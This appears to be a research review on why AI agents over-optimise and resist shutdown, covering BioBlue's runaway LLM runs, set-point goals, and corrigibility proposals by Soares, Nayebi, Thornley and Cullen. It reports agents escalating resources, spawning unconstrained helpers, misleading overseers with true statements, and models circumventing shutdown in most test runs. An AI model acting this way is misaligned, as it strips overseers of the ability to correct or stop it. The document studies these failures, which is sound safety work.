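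In another run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at a time, from 15 to more than 300. The level of that resource ended 10,978 units too high. The first resource's level was only 3 units from its target, so the model had not simply stopped following the task.

A third task had no set points. The model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two resources, and each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku started one run with a fairly even split, but from the eleventh step it put all 10 units into the first resource. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the reward for each resource were the logarithm of its total, putting the last 10 units into the second resource would have earned nearly seven times as much.

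Telling the models that balancing the resources was beneficial helped but did not prevent the failure. GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Shruti Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover once they had switched to this behaviour.

*BioBlue* presents selected runs and no overall rates, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. It argues that averages would hide the pattern, because runs fail at different times and in favour of different resources. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but a count of failed runs would have avoided the problem.

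*BioBlue* suggests that training on a weighted sum of rewards might teach models to favour extremes, or that models might fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. The abstract of its third version favours a simpler explanation, that models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The run that went up in steps of 5 looks very much like this. Researchers could easily test this explanation by hiding the history, because each step shows the current levels and the model doesn't strictly need its earlier messages. If the failures then disappeared, a hidden wish to maximise would be a poor explanation. The abstract doesn't explain why the failures occur only with several objectives.

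The February 2026 revision covers only the same two models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some related evidence from a simulated stock market, where recent models told to maximise a hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when their context contained a record of weaker models drifting from the goal, they often drifted too and did not return to it. So newer models may keep to a goal better but still copy other models' drift, although this test involved one unlimited goal and no set points.

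*BioBlue* shows that describing a bounded goal in a prompt doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. It gives little evidence about what would happen if developers trained a language model on such goals, because the rewards in these tests were only text and changed nothing in the model. One reader of Pihlakas's essay suggested that developers could begin by giving a model five quite different tasks at once during reinforcement learning, so that it learns to leave a task that is going well and work on another.

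### Being surer of the same goal

An agent can have a modest goal and still want enormous resources to make sure it achieves that goal. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and a thief might take them all. If the penalty is the square of the difference from 100, the penalty for an empty bin is 10,000.

| Precaution | Chance of theft | Expected penalty | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
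| None | 1% | 100 | |
| A lock | 0.1% | 10 | 90 |
| A wall | 0.01% | 1 | 9 |
| A fortress | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every precaution gains the agent some points, so an agent with no other goals would never stop adding them. If each precaution also loses it 10 points by disturbing its other goals, it will fit the lock, which gains more than that, and leave out the wall, which gains less. Several set points can therefore stop the escalation, but only if they cover what the wall would damage. The agent would lose no points by building a fortress on land that none of its goals cover.

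Pihlakas recognises a version of this problem in safety goals. An agent with an overriding duty to do no harm might use all its resources to check that it has done none, so safety checks need diminishing returns too.

A reader of the essay took the argument further. Even if the agent were also lazy, so that effort was mildly unpleasant and the fortress wasn't worth building, it could rent a server, copy its own code without the laziness, and let the copy work to raise the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%. The reader argued that giving the agent other goals wouldn't help, because it could eat lunch while the copy built the fortress.

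Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and described set points as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Pihlakas also disputed that building a helper has no downside for the main agent, because the main agent remains responsible for what the helper does. That would restrain only an agent designed to care about being held responsible. A related reply, that a properly built helper would also have balanced goals, assumes that the main agent wants to build it properly.

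Pihlakas's better reply is that the main agent would expect a helper that pursues only one goal to disrupt its other set points, and would consider this before launching it. As with the fortress, this reply covers only damage that the agent measures and can foresee.

Pihlakas also pointed out that someone who orders 100 paperclips will probably collect them, after which nobody needs to guard the bin. That removes the incentive to keep guarding when a task has an end, but many goals with set points have no end. Hunger returns every day, and Pihlakas accepts in the essay that such goals can be unlimited over time, though limited at any moment. An agent that has to keep a building at 20 degrees for a century has a reason to secure a century's supply of fuel, unless it heavily discounts the future.

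Another reader thought the design would suit agents of roughly human ability that cannot make many copies of themselves. This limit seems reasonable, since both the fortress and the helper require an agent that can do a great deal with little effort.

Pihlakas has proposed a grid world to test part of the objection. The main agent will be able to create two kinds of helper, one with balanced goals and one that maximises without limit, and will have to learn to create only the first. The helpers will follow fixed rules at first. In a later version for language models, the main agent would write its helper's instructions, so researchers could see whether its limits carry over to the helper.

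## Do separate reward channels make an agent easier to correct and shut down?

An agent guarding 100 paperclips has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't guard them after someone shuts it down. The same is true of agents with almost any other goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it in spite of this incentive. They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions for its goals:

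1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

They did not know of any design that met all five.

### Why a reward for shutting down is hard to set

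The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its task while the button is untouched, and for shutting down once someone presses it. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By giving up 1 point of task reward, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected reward depends on what shutting down is worth:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
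|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent interferes with its shutdown button if the reward for shutting down is too low. If the reward is too high, the agent tries to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button. Only a reward that matches the value of the task removes both incentives, and the right amount changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

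Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. They rejected this because an agent that gains from misleading people would search for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They argued that designers should build a system that never runs that search, even if the designers expect it to fail.

### Five scores and an off switch

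*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a five-part reward and proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises it is corrigible. The proofs use a version of the off-switch game, which has one assistant and one person. Suppose the assistant plans to delete some old files. It can see what is in them, while the person knows which ones a colleague still needs. The assistant sends a message and then deletes the files without asking, waits for approval, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the person either approves or switches it off.

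In the original game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the assistant is unsure what the person wants and waits because the person's decision is informative. That incentive can be fragile. When each side sees only part of the situation, giving the person more information can make the assistant less willing to wait. Nayebi therefore rewards waiting directly, as the first of five scores:

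| Score | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | −1 or 1 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 |
| Low impact | Minus the side effects | −1 to 0 |
| Task | How useful the result is | −B to B |

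The low-impact score adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a list of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty depends on the size of the change, not its direction, so it applies both to smashing a vase, which makes some goals harder to achieve, and to taking over a bank account, which makes many goals easier.

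In Nayebi's version, each item on the list scores the state of the world from 0 to 1, and the agent averages these scores over its beliefs. If there are ten items and an action lowers one score from 0.9 to 0.4, the impact is 0.05. A February 2026 revision of the paper adds an item for whether the agent's values are unchanged, which discourages the agent from rewriting them.

### Working out the weights

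The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights, w₁ to w₅, must be in descending order and meet three conditions:

w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅

w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅

w₄ > (2B/c)w₅

Here B is the highest possible task score and c is the smallest impact that counts. If both are 1, then weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough, because 7 is more than 6.5, 4 is more than 2.5, and 3 is more than 2. The reason these conditions work is that the worst result of each safe choice then beats the best result of the unsafe one:

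| Choice | Worst total if safe | Best total if unsafe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, or don't | 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 | −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 | 1 |
| While waiting, tell the truth or lie | 7 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 7 | 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| While waiting honestly, have no impact or some | 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 | 7 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 9 | 1 |

The best policy is therefore to wait, tell the truth, avoid side effects and only then maximise the task score. The weight for switch access, 5, doesn't appear in any of the three conditions because waiting never damages the switch in this game, so an agent that waits already gets the best possible score for switch access.

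The conditions are stricter if smaller impacts count. If c is 0.1, w₄ must be more than 20 times w₅, so the weights could be, for example, 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. In the revised paper, Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to a fixed minimum or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up exaggerates harmless changes, whereas a threshold allows small ones.

### One number after all

Nayebi also claims that no single scalar reward can make an agent meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. Yet the weighted sum in the five-part design is itself a scalar reward.

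The two results are compatible because the negative one makes strong assumptions about the reward. It assumes that shutting down earns 0 forever, that the agent can replace its future rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward, and that some catastrophes earn a positive reward. An agent with this reward will avoid shutdown whenever it expects to earn something by continuing, and will tamper with its reward whenever it can. The proof adds a large reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, so the agent pursues the catastrophe too.

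This warning is reasonable for a carelessly chosen reward, but it doesn't apply to every scalar reward. The weighted sum avoids the problem because it gives a low score to acting without approval. Nayebi acknowledges in the revised paper that the scores are "linearly combined" and credits the gaps between the weights with avoiding the negative result. The gaps matter, but a designer can build them into a single scalar reward.

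Keeping the scores separate wouldn't solve the tampering problem either. An agent that cared about its future scores, and could replace all five with large constants, would have the same reason to tamper as an agent with a scalar reward. The design avoids this by using the agent's present scores to judge tampering, but a design with a scalar reward could do the same.

The protection seems to come from measuring deference, honesty and impact at all, and from limiting the task score. If the task score could reach 20 instead of 1, the first condition would fail, because 7 is less than 4 + 1.5 + 20. If the task score had no limit, no finite weights would be enough. The designer would then need a strict order of priority, like the Safety First preferences that Shakerinava and colleagues describe.

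Separate scores still help a developer design and check the reward, even if the agent receives only the total. The developer can test the truthfulness score by itself, and must know the range of each part to calculate the margins.

### From one decision to many

In a longer game, the assistant makes a decision every round and can create other agents. Nayebi satisfies the fourth condition by requiring every new agent to inherit the same five scores. This shows what a new agent would need to be corrigible, but not that the assistant would choose to build such an agent if it had other options.

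Looking ahead causes a bigger problem, because a choice now can affect later rewards. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the proof allows for a difference of up to 40 points in every later round. The discounted total of these differences has to be less than the smallest margin, which is 1:

40 × γ/(1 − γ) < 1

This is true only if the discount factor γ is below 1/41, which means a point in the next round counts for less than 0.025 of a point now. Designers commonly set γ at 0.9 or higher.

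Choosing other weights helps only a little. No weights can meet the proof's condition if γ is 1/9 or more, although Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 when the smallest counted impact is 1. The weights have to stay in descending order, so their sum is always more than four times w₄, while the margin for impact is always less than w₄. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range, but this could also shrink the margins.

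The assistant can gain by avoiding shutdown, although the proof's failure to cover it doesn't establish this. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the assistant expects the person to switch it off this round but would get approval in every later round. If it waits, it earns 7 points for deference and then nothing more, assuming it can't earn these points while off. If it acts without asking, it loses 7 points now but can earn 7 in each later round, worth 63 after discounting. Ignoring one refusal therefore gives it a total of 56 instead of 7, and the other penalties for a single violation are too small to change the result.

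Strict priorities wouldn't prevent this. An agent that ranked its total deference score above everything else would make the same choice, since deferring in many later rounds outweighs one failure to defer. A better fix would be to keep crediting the agent 7 points a round after shutdown, so that waiting is worth 70 in total. This is a version of the balancing that Soares and colleagues used, and it works with a single reward.

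### What the scores can miss

Nayebi also proves a bound for agents whose scores are learned and therefore imperfect. In the one-round game with the example weights, the chance of failure is at most

7/3 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

Even with perfect planning, keeping this below 1% requires a scoring error of at most about 0.001, on a total that ranges from −20 to 12. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible situation, which is a much stricter requirement. A network can be accurate on average and still give a high truthfulness score to one unusual kind of lie, and an agent that searches for high scores may find that lie.

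The original paper describes the design as implementable and suggests measurements for current language models, such as using the probability of a stop token to measure deference. The revised version describes the design as a guide to what developers should measure and says it is not a ready-to-use solution for current models.

The safety scores can also discourage useful work. The impact score includes effects that occur after the person replies, so it can penalise an action that the person has approved. Suppose an approved action is worth 1 for the task but has an impact of 1, while a refusal is worth 0 and has no impact. With the example weights, an honest assistant scores 7 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 9 if the person approves and 7 + 4 = 11 if the person refuses. The assistant would therefore score higher by choosing true statements that discourage approval. Nayebi's proof avoids this case by assuming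 that the assistant always has a truthful option with no impact. The requirement to wait would also greatly slow an agent that takes thousands of small steps a day, because a person would have to approve each one.

An assistant can also appear to defer while withholding what the person needs to know. It might ask permission to "update the calendar program" without mentioning that the update will lock the person out next month. It would have waited for permission and said nothing false. Nayebi expects the impact score to catch messages that are true but misleading, and the score would catch this one if access to the program were on the list. But large weights deter only the violations that the scores detect, which is the weakness that Soares and colleagues found in penalties.

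Approval is useful only if people judge well when to give it. Nayebi gives the example of an assistant that always defers to someone who always approves. The assistant is fully corrigible, yet it carries out a harmful task every time. The guarantee that people benefit therefore requires an overseer who switches the assistant off whenever its action would be worse than shutting down.

If an attacker changes the agent's scores, there may be no reliable way to check what it will do. Nayebi imagines an agent that runs an arbitrary computer program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. Predicting whether the agent will ever misbehave means predicting whether the program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. The result applies to methods that must work for every possible agent with no time limit, so a developer may still manage to verify a particular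 simple agent.

Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is easier, because a developer can run it many times in simulation. Nayebi presents this as a way to certify that the agent never misbehaves within those steps. But the test in the proof passes an agent if its estimated rate of misbehaviour is below 25%, so one that misbehaves in 10% of runs could easily pass.

### Having no preference about when to stop

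Instead of making deference outweigh the task, a designer could try to remove the agent's interest in staying switched on. This requires incomplete preferences, meaning that the agent leaves some pairs of options unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need both incomplete preferences and goals that no amount of progress on a lesser goal can outweigh.

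*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. For example, an agent would prefer scoring 5 to scoring 3 in a life of 50,000 steps, and 9 to 7 in a life of 100,000 steps. It would have no preference between scoring 5 in the shorter life and 9 in the longer one.

Having no preference between a shorter and a longer life differs from being indifferent between them. If the shorter life's score rose from 5 to 6, an indifferent agent would choose it, because a small improvement breaks a tie. An agent with no preference still wouldn't favour either life, much as a judge who cannot rank justice against mercy might not be swayed by slightly more mercy. So the designer doesn't have to find the exact reward that balances shutting down against carrying on.

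Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect the probability of each lifespan. It should therefore never accept a lower score at every lifespan to make a longer one more likely. Suppose it has a 65% chance of a short life with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a long life with a score of 9. Asking for more time changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. This raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary agent would ask, but Thornley's agent would not, because asking lowers its score in both the short life and the long one.

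A single utility number for each life cannot represent these preferences because they are incomplete. The training method still uses a scalar reward, but one that depends on the agent's earlier choices. The agent faces the same situation several times and cannot tell which attempt it is on. Its reward for each attempt is its score divided by the best possible score for the lifespan it chose, multiplied by a factor that shrinks if it has already chosen that lifespan often. The agent does best by choosing its lifespan at random and doing the task well each time.

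### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested this reward in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that collected coins in grid worlds. The agents learned to vary how long they ran before shutdown and to collect coins effectively at each length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. They measured neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same lifespan and 1 if it picks each of two equally often. They also measured usefulness, the share of the best possible score that the agent earned for the lifespan it chose. In unfamiliar grid worlds, agents trained with the new reward had a neutrality of about 0.75, against 0 for agents trained with an ordinary reward. Their usefulness was also higher, at 0.74 against 0.67 with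 PPO and 0.64 with A2C. The researchers suggest that random choices kept the agents from relying too much on details of the training layouts.

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported near-perfect neutrality for a language model. They later found that the order of the options partly explained some of these results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled options. According to the October update of *Towards shutdownable agents*, four open models trained with the new reward scored 0.65 to 0.88 for neutrality on new kinds of task, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for copies trained with an ordinary reward. Usefulness was at least 0.99 for all of them.

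The researchers then gave the models choices that had not been part of their training, like the one between 5.1 and 5.5 points. The table shows how often each model accepted lower scores in exchange for a better chance of running longer. In the last two columns, doing so raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Ordinary reward | New reward | Ordinary reward, small gain | New reward, small gain |
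|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The effect is consistent but limited. On the main test, every model still accepted a sacrifice to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of cases or more. The new reward did more than randomize the models' answers, since randomness alone would not have pushed two of the rates below 50%. The models still changed their chances of shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved their score without any sacrifice. All of these were written choices about an imaginary shutdown, so they don't show what the models would do if they could interfere with a real one.

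### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can often do more good with a longer life. In one grid world, the agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the longer life offered 100 coins and the shorter life 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins. Its usefulness score would still be perfect, because that score compares its result only with the best possible result for the lifespan it chose.

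Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, and the team plans to test this. The loss of usefulness should be small when an agent can't affect how long it runs, but Thorstad's example is a serious problem for an agent that has to decide whether a job deserves more time.

Neutrality also may not stop an agent from creating a helper that resists shutdown, if the helper would improve the agent's results at every lifespan. In reply to a reader, the researchers accepted that their proposal doesn't guarantee against this. They expect most helpers to be copies of the agent, which would also be neutral, and think the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide any that weren't.

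No published experiment seems to directly compare how merged and separate reward signals affect corrigibility. Nayebi's paper contains proofs but no experiments, and Cullen and colleagues compared two scalar rewards. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the sum of Nayebi's five scores and another with a separate value function for each score, then count how often each copy ignores a refusal.

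They would have to give both copies the same instructions, because wording can strongly affect whether a model allows shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction to put shutdown above everything else in the prompt lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.
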